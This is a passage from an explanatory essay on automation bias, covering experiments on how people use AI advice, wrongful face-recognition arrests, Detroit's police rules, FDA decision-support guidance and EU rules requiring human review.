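| All patrols to the leading district | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Under the first rule, ten weeks of new data seem to confirm that North has 60% of the crime. Under the second, North seems to have four times as much crime as South. If South really had twice as much crime as North, the second rule would never reveal it, because no patrol would go to South.

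Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues modelled predictive policing software in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), when many American police forces were using it. In their model, the police choose between two districts by drawing a coloured ball from an urn, and add another ball of that district's colour whenever they find an incident there. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, nearly all the patrols eventually go to it.

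They also proposed a correction, which gives less weight to incidents from places that police were already likely to visit. In the two-district example, the police could divide each district's incidents by its patrols. This gives 10% in both districts under the first rule, but it wouldn't work for South under the second rule, because South would have no patrols.

The loop is weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, than for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them. The urn is a mathematical model and doesn't measure how far any real city's records were distorted.

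### When consistency is an improvement

Supporters of consistent compliance can reply that human judgement is often worse. Two officers may treat the same file differently, and one of them may be prejudiced. If officers face extra work or penalties for departing from a recommendation, they have less room to act on a whim or a dislike.

McLaughlin and Spiess's main result assumes that the officer and the organisation agree on how bad each mistake is. They note that compliance may improve decisions when the two disagree.

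Suppose an officer in the benefits office dislikes a certain group and treats wrongly stopping their payments as costing 1 unit instead of 6. She stops their payments when the chance that they are ineligible is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose also that when the system recommends continuing the payments, she loses 5 units if she stops them and the family proves eligible. Her threshold then rises to (1 + 5)/(1 + 5 + 4), which is the correct 60%. But the same penalty raises a fair colleague's threshold from 60% to 11/15, or 73%, so he will continue to pay some families who are probably ineligible. The office therefore gains only if the penalty prevents more harm by restraining prejudice than it causes by overriding good judgement.

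An organisation therefore needs to know why its staff depart from the advice, and the reasons can be disputed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges were less willing to follow harsh recommendations for young defendants. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so judges who followed the system more closely would depart from that tradition, even though they would be more consistent by the system's standard.

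The system's own mistakes must also do less harm than those it prevents, and its records must not simply repeat old prejudice, as North's did. A faulty rule makes the same mistake about the same people every time, unlike a careless officer, whose mistakes are scattered across many kinds of people. HMRC applied the same test to everyone, but the test misread an ordinary journey home to Northern Ireland. About 800 of the claimants whose payments HMRC stopped lived there.

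Once somebody notices a repeated mistake, correcting it with a rule change is much simpler than changing the habits of many officers. With one such change, HMRC stopped applying the new scheme to Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. But it learned how badly the first rollout was going mainly because the families it had flagged kept phoning.

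## Displays and workflows that have been tested

HMRC kept using travel data when it restarted its child benefit checks, but changed the order of the steps. An organisation that can't make its flags more accurate can still change what its staff see, when they see it and what they have to do before acting. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly with advice that was right far more often than sepsis alerts are.

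### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest change is to have people record their own answer before the software shows its own. This takes little time, but people may still switch to the software's answer, as players of the drone game did with the robot's. No group in that game saw the robot's answer before giving their own, so the results can't show whether answering first helped.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and hide the AI's answer from everyone who judges the case. Their workflow, the hybrid confirmation tree, has three steps:

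1. A person and the AI each judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated this workflow using ten datasets from earlier studies, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. Each dataset included judgements made with and without AI advice. The researchers combined the AI's answer with the unaided judgements of every possible pair of people, then compared the results with those of people who had seen the advice. The workflow was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Its main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

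The two set-ups differ most in how they settle disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person sees the advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. This improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than the adviser set-up when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be less accurate overall than the adviser set-up with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

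The tree also fails when people can barely do the task. In one set, people could identify fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A tie-breaker who is practically guessing loses much of the AI's accuracy, and Berger and colleagues' formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70% in that case. Elsewhere, people of middling skill gained almost 10 points over the adviser set-up with a strong tie-breaker but lost about 3 with a weak one. Part of the tree's advantage may come from having a second opinion, since the adviser set-up used only one person per case.

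This workflow is poorly suited to low-precision flags. Suppose a hospital used the tree to decide which of the 575 flagged patients in the earlier example should get the drastic treatment. The AI's flag already counts as a "yes" vote for all of them, so a patient gets the treatment if either doctor diagnoses sepsis. Suppose also that each doctor recognises 80% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly diagnoses it in 10% of the others, and that the two doctors' mistakes are unrelated. As before, the treatment gains 20 units for a patient with sepsis and loses 10 for a patient without it.

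| Who gets the treatment | Patients with sepsis | Patients without | Second opinions | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first doctor diagnoses | 64 | about 50 | 0 | 785 |
| Anyone either doctor diagnoses (the tree) | about 77 | about 94 | about 462 | about 595 |
| Only those both doctors diagnose | about 51 | about 5 | about 114 | about 975 |

The tree does worst, even before counting the doctors' time, because a flag that is wrong six times in seven counts as a full vote. Used as designed, the tree would also require somebody to judge all 10,000 patients, which is the work the alert was supposed to save. The hospital does better if it uses the flag only to choose which patients the doctors examine.

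### Forcing people to think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants had to change an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, some only after making their own choice, and some only after a delay. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. But participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

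Later experiments suggest that requiring people to ask for advice does little to deter them when asking takes only a click. In the film experiments, participants who had to open the chatbot themselves did so for most questions. They got only slightly more answers right than participants in another experiment who saw the chatbot's answer automatically.

A reflection step worked better for one of the language models that Liu and Gao tested when it gave the model something specific to check. The same may be true of people, but that is an open question. A hospital could try it by asking a doctor to name one sign of sepsis that the alert did not use.

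### Warning about errors

A warning is easy to add, since it can be a single sentence on a screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings in an invented medical task. Participants judged whether a patient had a fictional disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. An AI label above each picture was right for 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark cells, although most people could classify these correctly by looking.

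In the first experiment, 175 students read either nothing about the AI's accuracy, that 80% of its recommendations were correct, or that 20% were wrong. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

| | No information | "80% correct" | "20% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI's labels | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| After the AI was switched off | 19% | 13% | 7% |

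The results favour describing the AI by its errors, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the period with AI labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving an error rate than for any particular wording. All three groups made about the same number of mistakes on the other samples, so the warning did not make participants reject good advice.

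The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they had still followed many of its mistakes. A warning that named the kind of sample the AI misjudged might have helped more, but the researchers did not test one.

A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. People who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, while people who did not read it misclassified about 30% of them. A third experiment added a group who worked without AI, and they made fewer errors than the people who had AI labels, even those who had read the warning.

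Participants read the warning once, shortly before starting, whereas a nurse who sees the same sentence at every alert for a year may stop noticing it. The invented AI was also much more precise than a sepsis alert. Even in the version where all its errors were false positives, 30 of its 40 positive labels were correct.

### "Look here" or "do this"

A system can draw attention to a decision without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. The researchers summarize the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* At critical moments, the software showed players the best move in some games and told them only that the moment was critical in others. They also played some games without help.

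Showing players the best move and only alerting them that a good move existed both improved their results. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After an alert, they played better afterwards as well. For expert players, the alert provided over 70% of the benefit of showing the move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because they often couldn't find the good move even when they knew there was one.

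The researchers think that players shown the best move put in less effort and were then unprepared for the new position. One participant admitted to becoming lazy. Another possible reason is that a computer's best move may lead to a position that only a computer can play well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a later chess study based on models of how people play, argues that an assistant should recommend the move that works best given what the person is likely to do next.

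The chess software was almost always right, so the experiment can't show how either signal works when most flags are false. A false move recommendation would probably do more harm than a false alert, because a player who follows it makes a bad move, while checking a false alert only takes some time. But the alert worked when it reliably marked critical moments. If six out of seven alerts had marked ordinary moments, players might have stopped slowing down for them, as people do with alarms that are usually false.

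### Showing a probability, a yes or no, or nothing

Harrell's argument for giving people probabilities depends on their ability to use them well. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in a working paper, *Calibrated Coarsening*, that professionals sometimes do better with less information. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject loan applications, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw a probability, and others saw only whether the probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

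The 50% cut-off worked best. Specialists who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the probability. Hiding the exact probability can help when a lender distrusts the software. Such a lender might reject an applicant shown as having a 60% chance of repaying, even though approving was the better choice because the bonus was the same for a correct approval and a correct rejection. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the lender can't tell this applicant from one with a 95% chance, and is more likely to approve both.

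This works only if the designer knows the right cut-off. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, that is approximately the risk level at which someone with only the AI's information would act. A hospital would therefore need a separate cut-off for each action, such as 5% for a bedside check and 33% for the drastic treatment. A two-level alert would provide both cut-offs, and would again separate the 100 high scorers from the other 475 flagged patients in the earlier example.

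The loan specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked, so making them follow it more often could only help. A doctor who has examined the patient does have such information. It matters most when a case is close, but she couldn't tell from a yes or no which cases were close.

Counts of people may be easier to understand than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 doctors to work out how likely patients were to have a disease after a positive test. They answered correctly 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% when it used numbers of people. An alert could similarly state that about six of every seven flagged patients do not have sepsis. The experiment tested what doctors understood but not how they treated patients.

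McLaughlin and Spiess propose showing nothing when the system is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, but did not test a display that hid only those predictions.

When most flags are uncertain, withholding the uncertain ones removes many correct flags too. If the hospital showed only the 100 highest-scoring patients, precision would rise from 14% to 45%, but the alert would find only 45 of the 100 patients with sepsis instead of 80. Staff might also assume that a patient who wasn't flagged was well.

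### Disclosing how good the system is

In the lie-detection experiment, people switched to a weak adviser's guesses less often when they knew its record. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied people who could also choose between systems. They gave 330 participants thirty decisions about skin cancer, loans and fake hotel reviews, each of which participants could make themselves or hand to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were designed to be right about 90% of the time and the bad ones about 15%.

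Some participants saw a label showing how accurate each system had been in tests. The label was only partly reliable because a third of the bad systems also had high test accuracy, as can happen when a product does well on its maker's data but fails elsewhere.

| Bad systems among the ten | Good systems among those with a high-accuracy label | Extra correct answers per ten with the label |
|---|---|---|
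| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The label did not significantly change how often people used AI, but it steered them towards better systems. It helped less as bad systems became more common, partly because of the base-rate problem. When nine systems in ten were bad, a system with a high-accuracy label was still probably bad, and participants would usually have done better answering on their own.

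A further group faced nine bad systems but also saw labels showing the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty. The labels helped them avoid the bad systems, and they got about three more answers in ten right than people who saw no labels. But they still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was far more accurate than most people at these tasks.

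The burden of disclosure falls mainly on the people who measure the system's record, such as hospital staff who have to find out what happened to the flagged patients.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation might help a user notice when the reason for a recommendation is bad, so many researchers expected explanations to solve the problem of over-reliance. For example, a doctor who learned that a sepsis alert was triggered by her own order for antibiotics would know that the alert added little information. But an explanation can also make a system look competent without making its mistakes easier to spot.

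Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.

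People who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and were more likely to hold it responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance without a matching improvement in people's ability to correct their mistakes.

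Their figures support a slightly different conclusion, which is that people who found the system more transparent seem to have followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, they made more good changes and more bad ones, and the two associations were almost equal in size (0.174 and 0.173). The advice was right half the time, so following it more often brought no clear benefit.

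The evidence about causes is also limited, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, and people who had followed the AI may have reported more trust to justify doing so. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with good changes (0.04) and bad changes (0.10), and both correlations could be due to chance given the sample size.

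Other studies give little reason to expect explanations to help. In the skin-cancer data that Berger and colleagues used, dermatologists who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

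### Which measures have the best evidence

The confirmation tree has the broadest support because it outperformed the alternatives in ten datasets, though only in simulation. Disclosure comes next, with randomised experiments by two teams. Both found that it made people less likely to follow weak advice, but it did not always make their final answers more accurate. Warnings worked in three experiments, but all three used the same simple task. The remaining measures rest on single experiments or indirect evidence. Explanations come last because researchers have tested them often and found no reliable benefit.

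| Measure, strongest evidence first | Main cost | Tested on advice that was mostly wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements and a tie-breaker | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases | No |
| Disclosing the system's record | Measuring the record | Yes |
| Warning about errors | Almost none | No |
| A yes or no at the right cut-off | Hides close calls | No |
| "Look here" signals | Thinking time, and less help for novices | No |
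| Forced reflection | Time, and users dislike it | No |
| Showing counts of people | Almost none | Only for understanding |
| Withholding uncertain output | Missed cases | No direct test |
| Explanations | Reading time, and possibly too much trust | No, but one test used advice that was wrong half the time |

Even the tests of disclosure did not resemble a sepsis alert. A lie detector that is right 20% of the time is less accurate than guessing among three people, so it is best ignored. With a sepsis flag that has a precision of 14%, a flagged patient is fourteen times as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random, so the best response is to check the patient without assuming that the flag is right. None of these experiments measured whether a display or workflow can get people to respond this way.

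## Rules on what a recommendation may decide

Hospitals and police forces can choose whether to adopt these displays and workflows. Police chiefs, courts, regulators and legislators have also made rules about what people may do with a recommendation. Some rules only label it as advice. Others require separate evidence before anyone acts on it, specify which software a regulator must review, or give the affected person a right to a human decision.

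### Calling a match a lead

When police in Jacksonville Beach investigated Robert Dillon, they had a rule against relying on face recognition alone. General Order 401.14, which took effect in April 2022, describes results from Florida's FACES system as "strictly investigative leads". Officers must act on the agency's own judgement of who the person is, and "not solely" on the search result.

According to the ACLU's complaint for Dillon, the order contains no steps for confirming a lead or ruling it out, and no standard for the quality of the picture. It sets no minimum evidence for a photo array or a warrant application, and gives no guidance on building an array around a match. It doesn't require officers to tell the judge about the software's limits, or a supervisor to review the application. It also covers only FACES, so it gives no guidance on results from other systems.

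An officer could therefore follow the order and still arrest the wrong person. Any second piece of evidence satisfies "not solely", even a line-up that repeats the software's mistake. An officer who compares two photographs and thinks they show the same man has also made a judgement of identity. The investigator in Dillon's case had used such a line-up and made such a comparison.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search that led to Dillon, also had Jalil Richardson arrested. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that software rated Richardson an 85% match for a man who sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the man sold the car. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and the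 witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

A court can give some force to a rule that matches are only leads. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when they arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio, according to his complaint. ID Tech reports that a judge let his lawsuit proceed and refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. An officer who might have to defend an arrest in court has a reason to look for more evidence, but the ruling came two years after Osorio went to jail.

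The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, similarly tells officers to treat matches as investigative leads only. Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, describes an arrest made despite this guidance. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor, so the account gives one side of a dispute.

Hampshire police arrested Choudhury on 8 January 2026, at the request of Thames Valley Police, on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Software had matched a security-camera picture of the burglar with a police photograph of Choudhury. The photograph was taken more than four years before the crime, and police had it only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. He had no convictions. When officers came to interview him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture, but he spent almost ten hours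 in custody before they released him.

*Automated facial recognition software*, a note from Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers are handling his claim for damages, cites tests that the National Physical Laboratory published in December 2025. When the right person was not in the database, the software in some circumstances still proposed somebody in 4.0% of searches for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. A match for an Asian suspect could therefore be much weaker evidence than a match for a white one, but under the guidance both are simply leads.

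### Requiring independent evidence

Detroit's police bought face-recognition software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. Their first policy, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), also gave matches a label. From September 2019, a match counted only as a lead, and the investigator had to continue with a thorough investigation. In February 2023, while a lead-only policy was in force, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match and a photo array, although she was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not.

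The current rules come largely from the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, facial recognition software had matched a blurry security-camera picture with his expired driving licence. A security contractor then picked him from a photo array, but had not been in the shop and had only watched the same footage. Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the new rules and lets the court enforce the settlement for four years.

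| | Jacksonville Beach, according to the complaint | Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the picture | No standard | An examiner describes the picture and rejects an unsuitable one |
| Before a photo line-up | No required evidence | Independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime |
| Before an arrest | Something besides the match | Independent, reliable evidence besides the match and any line-up |
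| Approval | No required review | Written approval from two commanding officers |
| Warrant application | No required disclosure | The full report on the match must be attached |

Detroit's line-up rules address the problem of counting the same evidence twice. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) argues that basing a line-up on a facial recognition match alone amounts to rigging it. Police may now hold a line-up only if other evidence points to the suspect, and they may not use the photograph that the software found. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the security contractor in Williams's case. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time.

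The report on a match must also include information that the Jacksonville email allegedly left out. It shows the original picture, lists anything that might make the result less reliable, such as shadow or the angle of the face, and gives the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database has five more photographs of a man and the software returned none of them, the match may depend on a chance likeness in one picture. Every report carries a warning that any match is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database.

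Some of Detroit's other checks are less independent. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve every lead, but they compare the same two faces as the first examiner. They may catch a careless comparison but are less likely to reject a close lookalike.

The rules also allow Detroit police to use face recognition only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious kind of home invasion. Police could not now run the search that led to Williams, because the crime was shoplifting. The list also excludes attempting to lure a child, the crime in Dillon's case.

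### Better checks or fewer searches?

Detroit has had no publicly known wrongful arrest from face recognition since Woodruff's, but its police have almost stopped using the software. The number of searches for 2020 comes from BridgeDetroit, and the later figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Annual Report on Facial Recognition, 2021* (2022), a presentation called *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the week before Christmas. The table omits 2022.

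| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match | Known wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 | 1 (Williams) |
| 2021 | 139 | 95 | 0 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 1 (Woodruff) |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025, to 21 December | 9 | 1 | 0 |

In the third known case, police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, before the first policy. The search in Williams's case also came before that policy, but police arrested him after it.

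The lack of known errors is weak evidence that the new checks work, because there have been so few searches. Even if all three known wrongful arrests had come from the 356 searches police ran in 2020, 2021 and 2023, the rate would have been less than 1%. At that rate, the 36 searches in 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.3 wrongful arrests, so there would probably have been none even without better checks. Some cases also take years to become public.

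Police figures show that the drop in searches began before the policy changes that followed the settlement, although the police told BridgeDetroit that those changes had led to it. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023) records 69 searches by 25 June 2023, or almost three a week. The weekly report for mid-October gives a total of 92, so the rate had halved since June. The police ran only ten more searches in the last eleven weeks of the year.

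The Detroit Police Department had already changed its rules before the settlement. Woodruff's lawsuit became national news in August 2023. That month, the department approved *Facial Recognition* (2023), which required two commanding officers to agree in writing before an arrest. By the end of the year, a *Transmittal of Written Directive* (2023) had added the requirement for independent evidence before a line-up. In March 2024, the department told the city's police commissioners in its *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024) that investigators had to document corroborating evidence before any arrest. The settlement therefore made much of the existing policy enforceable in court and barred the department from weakening it for four years.

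The stricter rules may have discouraged searches. If a match can't justify a line-up, and an arrest requires other evidence, an investigator has less to gain from requesting a search. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but police may also catch fewer culprits. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many arrests or convictions have followed from face recognition, so nobody can compare the two effects.

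Investigators could in theory have moved their searches to the Michigan State Police, who run searches for local forces. Detroit's police say their reports include these searches. BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count and was told the records would cost $1,000.

An audit required by the settlement may provide a better test of the corroboration rule. The department had to review every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and record whether there was independent evidence. The audit should show how often officers relied on a match and a line-up alone, and therefore how many arrests the new rule would have prevented. The police told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that they had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

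### Separating advice from a medical device

While Detroit's rules govern how people use a recommendation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which recommendations can reach doctors without its review. Software that diagnoses disease can be a medical device, and makers usually need to give the FDA evidence before selling any but the lowest-risk devices. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that only supports a health professional's decision. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on this exemption.

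Exempt software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a test or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

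The fourth condition makes the difference between advice and a decision a legal one. In 2022, the FDA interpreted the conditions strictly because of automation bias, the problem named in the title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency reasoned that doctors are more likely to rely too much on software when it gives a single answer instead of several options, and when they have little time. Its guidance therefore denied the exemption to single answers, urgent warnings, and risk scores for a particular disease.

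The revision of January 2026 keeps the four conditions, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains, but relaxes how the agency applies them:

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Device | Still technically a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
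| A risk score | Device | Can be exempt, such as a score for future cardiovascular risk based on established clinical data |
| A prediction of an imminent event | Device | Device |

The row on single recommendations follows Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, and the cardiovascular risk example comes from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a decision not to enforce the rules is weaker than an exemption, because the FDA can withdraw it for one product or a whole category. The firm adds that software that analyses an image to produce findings is still a device, so the revision does not exempt the kind of system that Agarwal and colleagues gave to radiologists.

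One reasonable argument for allowing single recommendations is that, when only one treatment is appropriate, a rule requiring a second would make the software add a bad option. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that its conditions went beyond the law and held back useful products. But the software may be wrong about which treatment is appropriate, and a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to notice the error.

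The exemption also depends on doctors being able to judge a recommendation from its stated basis. The evidence gives little support for this, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. A doctor with time to read the basis may still do no better than one who saw only the recommendation.

None of the four conditions sets a minimum precision. A score that exaggerates everyone's risk of heart disease could therefore be exempt if it uses standard data and a doctor can see how it works. An accurate prediction that a patient will develop sepsis within hours would probably count as a device, because staff would have to act on it quickly. This division relies on doctors to check the slower advice, and it makes sense if they do.

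### Requiring a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

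The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay someone to approve whatever the software recommends. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities rejected such token involvement, writing that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which estimates how likely people are to repay. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method only in general terms and argued that it just supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

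The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were concerned that if only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

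Under this test, the responsibility of a score's maker depends on how closely other people's decisions follow the score, not on whether the maker calls it advice. EU law does not apply to the dispute over nH Predict, but a court using the same test there would compare the dates coverage ended with the dates the tool had predicted. The doctor's signature on each denial would not be enough to decide the case.

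The judgment gives no figure for "strongly". A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score is covered, but it is less clear whether one that rejects 60% of them after looking at their income is covered too. A scoring company may also not know how its customers use its scores. The test is how much a score influences the decision, so it applies whether or not the score is accurate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human reviewer needs. It covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when a system gives recommendations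 for humans to decide on.

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Like Detroit's second examiner, the second person would probably be comparing the same two faces as the first. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

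None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Requiring awareness of automation bias may also not be enough, since students in Vicente and Matute's experiment who could estimate the AI's error rate had still followed many of its mistakes. A maker could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a training slide that has little effect on anyone's decisions.

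### The reviewer who takes the blame

Requiring a human decision can make matters worse if the person blamed for a failure had little control over the automated system. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The operator can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects its maker and the organisation that chose to use it.

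In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies still make faulty systems look acceptable because an agency can point to the human who has the final say.

HMRC's child benefit suspensions fit this criticism well. Staff suspended each claim by hand, which would have satisfied a rule requiring only a human decision, but the temporary staff had little basis for disagreeing with the travel data.

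The benefits officer in the example based on McLaughlin and Spiess's model would still be penalized for disagreeing, even if a rule made her formally responsible for the decision. If the rule also required her to justify in writing each flag she rejected, but not those she accepted, she would follow bad advice more often.

These objections are strongest against rules that concern only a reviewer's state of mind. An auditor can't tell from an old case file whether an officer thought of a match as a lead, but can check whether the file contains evidence from before the line-up, whether the report on the match was attached to the warrant application, and whether two commanders signed. Specific duties also protect a conscientious officer, who can show a supervisor why a case isn't ready.

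These rules also apply to the organisation. If an agency must provide a payroll check before anyone stops a payment, the agency is at fault when the check is missing, whoever stopped the payment. Green would go further and require agencies, before they adopt a system, to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. Under that rule, HMRC would have had to test its temporary staff on the process they were going to use, instead of relying on the pilot.

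Officers can still meet specific duties carelessly. Detroit's form has boxes for the evidence that supports an arrest, such as a DNA match, phone records or "witness statements", and officers tick the same box for a weak statement as for a strong one. But the form goes to the prosecutor if the case leads to charges, and a defence lawyer may then obtain it. If only the witness statements box is ticked, the lawyer knows to examine those statements first.

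## Checking a recommender in use

Detroit's form records whether police had other evidence before an arrest, but not how often the software is right or how much its matches influence the officers who see them. An organisation has to keep measuring both on its own cases, because both can change.

Two American documents offer a starting point. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations define a system's purpose, test it, manage the risks they find and assign responsibility for each task. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the statistical models that banks use. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued it in April to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Neither document sets a minimum precision or gives a formula for reliance,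 so an organisation has to supply its own.

### Writing down the permitted uses

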